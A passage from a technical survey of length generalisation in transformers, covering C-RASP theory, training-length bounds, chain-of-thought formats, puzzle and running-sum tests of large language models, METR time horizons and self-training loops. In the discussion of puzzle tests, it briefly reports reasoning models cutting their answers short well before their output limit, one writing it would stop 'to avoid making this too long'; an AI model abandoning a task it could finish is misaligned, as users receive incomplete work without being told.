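To rule out cleverer programs, Huang and colleagues start with strings that contain only the letter a. At depth one, each count either rises by one with every new letter or stays at zero, so any weighted sum of counts changes by the same amount at each step and can cross a fixed threshold at most once. Beyond some length, each comparison at this depth is therefore always true or always false. The counts of those comparisons then also change by a constant amount at each step, so the same reasoning applies at every greater depth.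 The program must therefore give the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of a's, but the correct answer to "is the number of a's even?" changes with every added letter.

An extended version of C-RASP also lets a program test where a position falls in a repeating cycle, for instance whether it is even or odd, and look a fixed number of places back. A program can then recognise even-length strings of a's, because the position of the last a is also the number of a's, but it still cannot compute parity when other symbols come between the a's. The proof uses strings in which each a is surrounded by enough b's that the program cannot look back from one a to the previous one, and every a falls at the same point in the cycle. The positional tests then give no information about how many a's there have been.

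### The guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang and colleagues prove their theorem about an idealised learner, a mathematical procedure that nobody could run in practice. For each number n, the learner chooses from the transformers that can read up to n tokens, perform the task perfectly on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and work the same way wherever the input begins in their window. It chooses one with nearly the lowest penalty.

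The penalty steers the learner towards simple solutions. It rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the number of bits in each weight and the size of the weights. It also rises with attention between tokens based on position alone, which discourages accidental attention between tokens further apart than any in training.

If a C-RASP program can perform the task, then for all large enough n, every transformer the learner chooses after training on inputs of up to n/2 tokens is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The program provides a solution whose penalty stays below a fixed limit at every length, and only finitely many procedures have penalties below that limit. Once the training inputs are long enough to include the first mistake of each wrong procedure in this finite set, only correct procedures remain. The proof works for test inputs of any length relative to the training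 inputs, not just twice as long, provided the training length keeps growing as n does.

A transformer with learned positional encodings needs more of them to read longer inputs, so the learner chooses a different network for each value of n. To describe a procedure that these networks share, Huang and colleagues define a Limit Transformer, a hypothetical transformer with no limit on input length. The only positional information it can use is a token's place in a repeating cycle and the relative positions of nearby tokens. They prove that the learner succeeds with bounded penalties on exactly the tasks that a Limit Transformer can perform, and that every C-RASP program has an equivalent Limit Transformer.

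Limit Transformers cannot do some simple tasks, such as copying arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice knows the first half of an input and Bob knows the second. For Bob to work out what a Limit Transformer computes in his half, Alice only has to send him some totals, and the length of her message grows with the logarithm of the input's length. But to copy an arbitrary string, Bob may need all of Alice's half, which grows in proportion to the input. Addition of ordinary numbers fails for the same reason, since adding 0 to a number amounts to copying it.

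This does not contradict the results from networks that learned to add 100-digit numbers, because those networks used index hints or other positional encodings, and the theorem covers only learned absolute encodings or none. Huang and colleagues also prove that parity has no C-RASP program, but they do not know whether Limit Transformers can perform some tasks that C-RASP cannot. Their prediction that transformers will fail on longer parity strings therefore rests partly on experiments.

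### Testing the predictions task by task

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as never containing 000. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to longer strings in those 13 languages but not in the other four.

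The theory also explains why transformers copied longer strings well if no symbol occurred twice, but badly if symbols could repeat. With unique symbols, a network can find the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and write the symbol that followed it. If a symbol repeats, several earlier occurrences match. The method for unique symbols has to look one place back, so its C-RASP program uses positional information. As predicted, networks without positional encodings failed even when symbols were unique.

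One of the four languages without a C-RASP program consists of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A recurrent network needs to remember only one bit to recognise it. A C-RASP program can count the a's and b's but has no general way to pick out the most recent one, and transformers trained on this language did not generalise to longer strings.

Before the final tests, Huang and colleagues searched for training settings that worked on inputs of up to 100 symbols. The successes therefore show that some settings generalise, but not how often an ordinary training run would. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this search.

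Real training differs from the idealised learner. It uses only a sample of inputs, and it adjusts the weights by gradient descent, making small changes that each reduce the error but may not lead to the best solution. It also omits the penalty, although Huang and colleagues show that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the penalty's positional part small in wide networks. A theory of an ideal learner also cannot explain why starting weights mattered so much in the experiments on 100-digit addition. C-RASP has predicted well which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs, but the theorem explains this success only for a simplified kind of learning.

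### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough but gives no way to find it. Even simple rules can agree on all short strings. For example, one rule might accept strings with at least as many 1s as 0s, while another also accepts strings in which 0s outnumber 1s by up to 1 per cent. The shortest string on which they disagree has 100 ones and 101 zeros. With a margin of 0.1 per cent, it has 1,000 ones and 1,001 zeros. In both cases, a learner trained on strings of up to 200 symbols sees no example on which the rules differ.

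*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds on length generalisation for Limit Transformers, covering those with one or two layers. The proof replaces a long string with a short one that has almost the same effect. If a transformer spreads its attention evenly, only the proportions of the symbols matter, so a short string with similar proportions produces nearly the same output as a string of a million symbols. So if two transformers agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on long ones too.

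For one layer, a sufficient training length is proportional to the larger of two quantities:

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε²

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the length of the positional cycle, S is the number of symbols, τ is how far back the transformer can use position, and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling Δ multiplies the second quantity by 128, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. The bound for two layers can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

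These are upper limits, so a shorter training length may be enough. Izzo and colleagues tested the general pattern with small trained transformers. In one task, a network had to average the digits at regular intervals, such as every third or every fifth position. As the test inputs grew longer, the error rose and then levelled off. This plateau was lower after training on longer inputs and higher when the positional cycle was longer. Both results fit the theory, though they do not test the exact powers in the formula.

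### Why there is no general formula

Suppose a learner knows only that some C-RASP program up to a certain size performs the task. There are finitely many programs up to that size, so some training length is enough to distinguish any two that behave differently. If the learner could compute this length from the size limit, it could collect all examples up to that length and test every program on them. Chen, Ma and Li found formulas for this length for programs of depth one and for a restricted class of depth two. For MAJORITY and other depth-one tasks, the required length grows only polynomially with the largest constant in the program.

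*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable formula for a length generalisation bound exists for C-RASP programs of depth two in general. The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

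They first break the equation into simple steps of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z, where c is a fixed number. A string represents the value of x by the number of x's it contains. Checking an addition is then easy, because the program only has to compare the number of x's plus the number of y's with the number of z's. Multiplication is harder. With capital letters as extra symbols, this string represents 2 × 3 = 6:

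xx zzy ZZY zzy ZZY zzy ZZY

The string contains two x's, three y's and six small z's. The program must check that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's. C-RASP cannot restart a count for each block, so the program uses the capital letters instead. At every small y, it checks that the small z's so far outnumber the capital Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every capital Y, it checks that the two counts are equal again. It uses other comparisons to check that the letters come in the right order.

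The complete program accepts a string only if it has one such piece for each step, with separators between them, and each variable has the same value throughout. If there were a computable bound on the training length, one could compare this program with one that rejects everything. If the two differed, they would differ on some string within the bound, so checking a finite number of strings would settle whether the equation has a solution. No algorithm can settle this for equations in general, so there is no such bound. Even for short programs, no computable function of program size can bound the length of the shortest accepted string.

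Programs that encode arbitrary equations are very different from the tasks people usually want a network to learn. The theorem rules out a general method for calculating a safe training length, even for a learner with every example and perfect optimisation. A system that tried to certify all its changes to itself by testing up to a calculated length would face the same obstacle. The theorem does not rule out success on a particular task, or a bound for a narrower class of tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long strings may help explain why trained transformers eventually fail on long inputs. But untrained positions and spreading attention explain many failures on simple tasks more directly.

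The result is compatible with the two-layer bound from Izzo and colleagues because their transformers respond gradually to small changes, whereas an exact comparison of counts requires a sudden jump. In a string of a million symbols, one extra "a" changes the proportions by about a millionth, but the correct answer may change from no to yes.

Yang and colleagues also show that the required training length has a computable bound for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision even inside attention. These transformers can count only up to some limit. The required length grows at most exponentially with the size of the transformer, and in the worst case it does grow that fast. For instance, a program that accepts strings with exactly 1,048,576 a's needs only 21 binary digits to write that number, but it differs from a program that rejects everything only on strings of more than a million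 symbols. However, the limit on counting means that these transformers cannot perform MAJORITY at every length.

### A few long strings or many short ones

These bounds assume the learner has every example up to the required length. There are about a million billion binary strings of length 50, so actual training can include only a tiny fraction of them. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many random examples a learner needs and how long they should be.

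One example task is deciding whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. No string of 14 or fewer letters can contain them all, so a training set limited to such strings has no positive examples. About three in a million random 15-letter strings contain them all. A learner could get positive examples by collecting millions of these strings or by using somewhat longer ones.

Henry and colleagues generalise this to all fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. As such a transformer reads a string, it moves through a series of stages and never returns to an earlier one, just as a letter that has been seen stays seen. Let C be an upper limit on the number of stages at which a learned transformer could start to differ from the correct one. If all s letters of the alphabet are equally likely, each new letter has at least a 1/s chance of moving the transformer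 to a later stage, until it reaches a final one. The share of strings of length K that reach a final stage is therefore at least the chance of C or more successes in K attempts, each with a 1/s chance of success. The bound on the error is a constant divided by the product of this share and the number of training strings.

With two letters and C = 10, and assuming that 1,000 strings would be enough if all of them reached a final stage, the formula gives these requirements:

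| Maximum length of strings | Share reaching a final stage | Strings needed | Total symbols, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1,024,000 | about 10,240,000 |
| 20 | 59% | about 1,700 | about 34,000 |
| 25 | 89% | about 1,130 | about 28,200 |
| 40 | almost 100% | about 1,000 | about 40,000 |

Doubling the string length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Increasing it from 25 to 40 saves few strings and uses more symbols in total. If the total number of symbols is limited, the training strings should therefore be long enough that most strings are informative, but not much longer.

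Henry and colleagues assume a learner that tries random weights until it finds a set that fits the training data. This favours rules that many sets of weights can implement. They also trained transformers by gradient descent on three kinds of task, including the alphabet task, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. As predicted, the networks often needed far fewer examples when the training strings were longer. Harder tasks required longer strings and more of them, while network size made relatively little difference. Henry and colleagues kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. The constants in their bounds are also so large that developers cannot yet use the bounds to work out how many examples an actual model needs.

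### Chain of thought with a fixed alphabet

All these results concern transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Writing out these steps, called chain of thought, makes transformers much more powerful in principle. Researchers describe the difference using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits can solve it with the same number of layers however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate computes "and", "or" or "not", or switches on when at least a certain number of its inputs are on. Parity belongs to TC0 because one layer can test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and a few more layers can combine the results.

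Under common assumptions about numerical precision, transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC0. With chain of thought and the right weights, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Researchers have therefore attributed the success of chain of thought to this extra power. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that this advantage disappears if length generalisation must also be guaranteed and the model writes its steps in a fixed alphabet, however many steps it writes.

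The proof uses Alice and Bob again, but now Alice has the whole input and Bob writes the chain of thought. Alice needs to send Bob only the values of the program's counts over the last few positions of the input. The number of possible messages is at most polynomial in the input's length, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and then look up the final answer in a table of all possible messages.

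Two of their test problems, evaluating nested logical formulas and tracking rearrangements of five objects, probably lie outside TC0, according to a standard conjecture. If the conjecture is correct, Huang and colleagues' idealised learner cannot always extend a fixed-alphabet chain of thought for these problems to much longer inputs.

Within TC0, chain of thought can still help if the steps have a suitable format. Parity has no C-RASP program that answers at once, but Kraus and colleagues give one that writes out its working. E stands for even and O for odd. For the input 1101, which has three 1s, the program works as follows:

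| Working so far | Number of E's and O's | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | writes E, since it starts from an even count of zero |
| E | 1 | switches to O |
| E O | 2 | switches to E |
| E O E | 3 | switches to O |
| E O E O | 4 | writes a separator, because it has one more letter than there are 1s |
| E O E O, separator | 4 | copies the last letter, O, as the answer |
| E O E O, separator, O | 5 | writes an end marker |

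The answer is odd. At each step, the program only has to compare two counts and look at the last few symbols. This format never requires the model to look up a particular digit, unlike a running parity written after each digit.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on parity problems up to length 30. Those trained with the E and O format remained accurate at length 60, while those trained with a standard chain of thought did not. The reported results come from the three best runs, which the researchers chose partly by performance on longer inputs, so an average run might do worse.

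### Marker tokens that make any computation possible

The limit to TC0 no longer applies if the set of symbols can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues prove that a transformer can then simulate any Turing machine using a chain of thought, and that their idealised learner can generalise this to longer problems. The length of the chain of thought is proportional to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes.

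The method gives every cell of the machine's tape its own marker token. The transformer can find a cell by matching its marker, so repeated symbols no longer cause confusion. It needs only to recognise whether two markers are the same or next to each other in a fixed order, without memorising each marker. This gives a theoretical reason why index hints help with addition.

Markers alone do not show what a cell currently contains. If the working recorded each new value, the transformer would have to find the most recent record for that cell, a kind of search that C-RASP cannot perform. The working therefore records each change of value instead. Suppose a cell starts at 0, then changes to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again. The records show two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so the cell must contain 1. The transformer can work this out by comparing the counts of each type of change, without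 finding the most recent one.

No actual model has an unlimited stock of tokens, but Kraus and colleagues note that about half as many markers as the model's maximum input length would be enough. During training, they start the markers at random points in the list, as the addition experiments did with index hints.

Marker tokens improved length generalisation on logical formulas and on rearrangements of five objects. With them, the networks handled rearrangement problems up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. Similar formats in prompts also helped three older open language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In one test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without showing any working. They did much better when comments in the code listed each variable's old and new values.

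However, somebody has to design the format, and it is often unclear how to describe an everyday problem as changes to the cells of a tape. The proof also does not show whether gradient descent would reliably learn such a format. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Yu Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which Kraus and colleagues cite, proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track rearrangements on longer inputs. This proof, too, needs a growing stock of markers to identify the steps.

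## Tests of large language models on long tasks

Most of the experiments and theorems above concern small networks that each learned a single task. General-purpose language models have trained on enormous amounts of varied text, write out long reasoning before they answer, and can often run programs. These advantages might remove the limits found in small networks, or only make them appear on longer tasks.

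### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake spoils the result. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Solving p^t = s gives t = ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
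|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When p is close to 1, the 50 per cent horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent looks minor on a single-step test, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 138.

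If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects its mistakes, it completes a task of t steps correctly with probability p^t. This decline is not a failure of length generalisation in the strict sense, because the thousandth step is no harder than the tenth. The formula is more useful as a baseline, since a model will do worse than p^t if its accuracy drops as the task goes on and better if it corrects its mistakes.

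### Puzzles that grow longer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that have learned to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces on a line have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles involved ferrying people across a river in a small boat and rearranging stacks of blocks.

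On small puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without reasoning. As they approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution methods for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry them out. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same size.

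Such a collapse is steep partly because of the puzzle itself. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if accuracy per move is constant, it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solved 90 per cent of puzzles with 6 disks would solve 81 per cent with 7, 43 per cent with 9 and 3 per cent with 11. But constant accuracy cannot explain where the mistakes occurred, because the first mistake would then come equally early whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, typically made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

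Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made three objections. The first, which is correct, is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. The second is that long solutions strain the limit on how much a model can write. However, at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, and most models failed before 9. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

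The third objection is that models can solve the Tower of Hanoi when allowed to answer with a program. Lawsen asked several models for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. The same short function works for any number of disks. But writing it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the result shows that the models could produce the rule, not that they had worked it out.

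Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objections about writing limits and impossible puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so output limits were not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

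On solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

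Models in these puzzles often start correctly and go wrong later. Sinha and colleagues took this as a sign that the models can work out the right steps but fail to carry them out. To test execution alone, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words and must add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total becomes −39.

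In the first test, open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, were given one word per turn and told to answer without reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. An average accuracy of about 95 per cent per turn would produce that result, and the model started well above this, so its accuracy must have fallen. Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge than the small ones had.

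The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost without error for many turns. When they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up each number. State tracking was thus the main difficulty, as it was for the small transformers that learned parity.

### Mistakes in the model's own history

Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

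When the history was completely correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, all the models became less accurate, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They say it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

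A model's accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Two models with the same accuracy on a single step can therefore differ greatly in how long a task they can complete.

The effect did not appear in the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations. Their earlier reasoning is also removed from the conversation after each turn, which may make them handle each turn more independently. Their written reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Asking a standard model to think step by step did not remove the effect.

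Other remedies had mixed results. Prompting models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma3 at first, but the model then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped considerably, since a model keeping a running total needs only the last total, but it would not work for a task in which an early detail matters later. Taking the most common of several answers helped only slightly.

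Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing records of failed agents. They estimate that something like it occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33 per cent in a simulated online shop and 48 per cent in simulated household tasks. These estimates are based on their reading of other people's notes, and an agent that repeats a bad search may do so because it cannot produce a better one, rather than because of self-conditioning.

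Their last experiment gave the model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of weights could not manage more than six. The best reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
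| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If p^t held, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. But the test checks only the final sum, so a model may also have made mistakes and corrected them.

Adding a list of numbers is easy in one respect, because a model can add groups of them separately and combine the results. The task belongs to TC0, the class that Kraus and colleagues use to mark the limits of guaranteed length generalisation. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of small matrices, which probably lie outside TC0. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again let models handle substantially longer problems.

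### Splitting a task into checked steps

If long histories and old mistakes cause errors, one remedy is to give the model a fresh start at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Earlier attempts at the puzzle had gone wrong within a few hundred steps. Their system, MAKER, gives the model only one move to work out per request, and repeats each request until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. With this method, language models completed more than a million steps, about the number 20 disks require, without a mistake.

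This is possible because voting makes errors much rarer. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. If voting stops when one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). For p = 0.99 and a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps, and the chance of a million steps without error is about 99 per cent. With a single request per step, an error would be almost certain within the first thousand steps.

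By the same formula, voting makes errors more likely if each vote is right only 40 per cent of the time. The right answer then wins 23 per cent of the time with a required lead of three votes, and 8 per cent of the time with a required lead of six.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) repeated the puzzle tests on newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at a low reasoning setting. The prompt included the best strategy, and the models could not use tools. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on every move, so voting works well. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but once there were 12 pieces of each colour it got a few wrong more than half the time, so voting can fail on those moves. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong that often with 15 pieces. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so they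 are not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

A model working on one move at a time has no chance to notice a mistake later. The method that gives *LEAD* its name therefore lets the model look ahead. It first takes several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they do not, the model writes out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any continuation that conflicts with moves already made, and counts votes for the next move among the rest until one leads by three. A wrong move can lead to a position that makes no sense under the strategy, which gives the model a reason to revise it. These are the shares of puzzles solved:

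| Model and pieces of each colour | Moves needed | One move at a time, with voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces but nearly always solved the longer one with 16, so length cannot explain the failure. Scattered failures like this suggest that the model does not apply one rule to every position, even with the rule in its prompt. Looking ahead greatly reduces these failures, but the system still accepts a wrong move if all the first votes agree on it.

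Pushkin and Abbé also found that a model's history can help it. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it usually got the following ones right too. This may be why it did better on larger puzzles when it could make several moves per request than when each move was a fresh request. The best way to split a task therefore depends on the model, so someone has to work it out for each one. Splitting also requires a task that consists of small steps and whose current state can be described briefly, which is true of a board game but not of most research or programming.

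### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person to complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The systems work as agents with tools, so the test is closer to ordinary use than a puzzle without code.

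The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, t. The curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. For example, with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the agent would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

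By this measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025. In February 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) warns against taking that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had few very long tasks and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was calling any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

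METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depends on judgement. For instance, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

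These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how many steps an agent takes. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for 12 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could be divided among 1,000 people. A long task in its sense is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes many steps but is not a long task in this sense. A person making one move per second would need 12 days to solve it by hand, but only minutes to write a program that does it.

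The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

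METR's results also cast doubt on the compounding formula. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success gets the same result six times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so if every task of that length were a string of equally risky steps, nearly all of them would give mixed results. Success evidently depends heavily on what a task contains, just as a few hard moves decided the outcome in Checkers Jumping.

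Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again can complete a task even if many of its steps fail. This works less well when nothing in the environment reveals the mistake. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, their performance dropped substantially. Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends from different starting levels.

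### Unknown training data and the use of code

Outsiders do not know how long the tasks in these models' training data were. Sinha and colleagues generate new dictionaries for every test, so no model can have memorised the sums. But GPT-5 may have practised on similar lists of thousands of numbers, in which case its score does not show that it can generalise from short tasks to long ones. Failures are also hard to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models did badly on River Crossing because large versions are rare on the web, and they concede that one cannot easily say which puzzles are harder for a model without knowing its training data.

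Comparisons within a single model avoid much of this problem. When researchers change the history, supply the solution method or split the task, the training data stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the change. The evidence for self-conditioning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any claim about how far a particular model can count. Newer models may not share the weakness. Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025 and describe their results as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

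Letting a model run code changes what these tests measure. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi works for 5 disks or 20, and the computer executes it without error, so a model that can write programs doesn't have to extend the procedure to more disks itself. Forbidding code therefore understates what the system can do for a user who wants the puzzle solved, but allowing it may hide whether the model applies a rule consistently, which a researcher may want to know.

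Code written in advance cannot make every decision in work such as debugging a large system, where someone has to judge whether a result is surprising and which idea to try next. Sinha and colleagues add that choosing and calling the right tools is itself a long series of steps that a model has to get right. To test length generalisation in this kind of work, researchers would need a model whose training data they know, tasks that get longer without changing in kind, and a reliable way to score the model's judgements along the way.

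## Experiments in which models train on their own answers

A model that fails on problems longer than its training examples could, in principle, write the missing examples itself. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tried this with small transformers in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Their method relies on models rarely failing completely on problems one step beyond their training. A transformer that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits may get most 17-digit sums right, so its answers can become the next training examples.

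The loop works like this:

1. Train a model on problems with correct answers, up to difficulty d.
2. Draw new problems of difficulty d + 1 and let the model answer them.
3. If necessary, discard answers that look wrong, without consulting the correct ones.
4. Train the model further on the original problems and all the self-labelled ones, taking half of the examples from the newest set.
5. Increase d by one and return to step 2.

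A program generates the new problems, so the model supplies only the answers. Most of the models had 14 million weights, no positional encoding, and no architectural features specific to arithmetic.

### How far the models got

| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Filter | Length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
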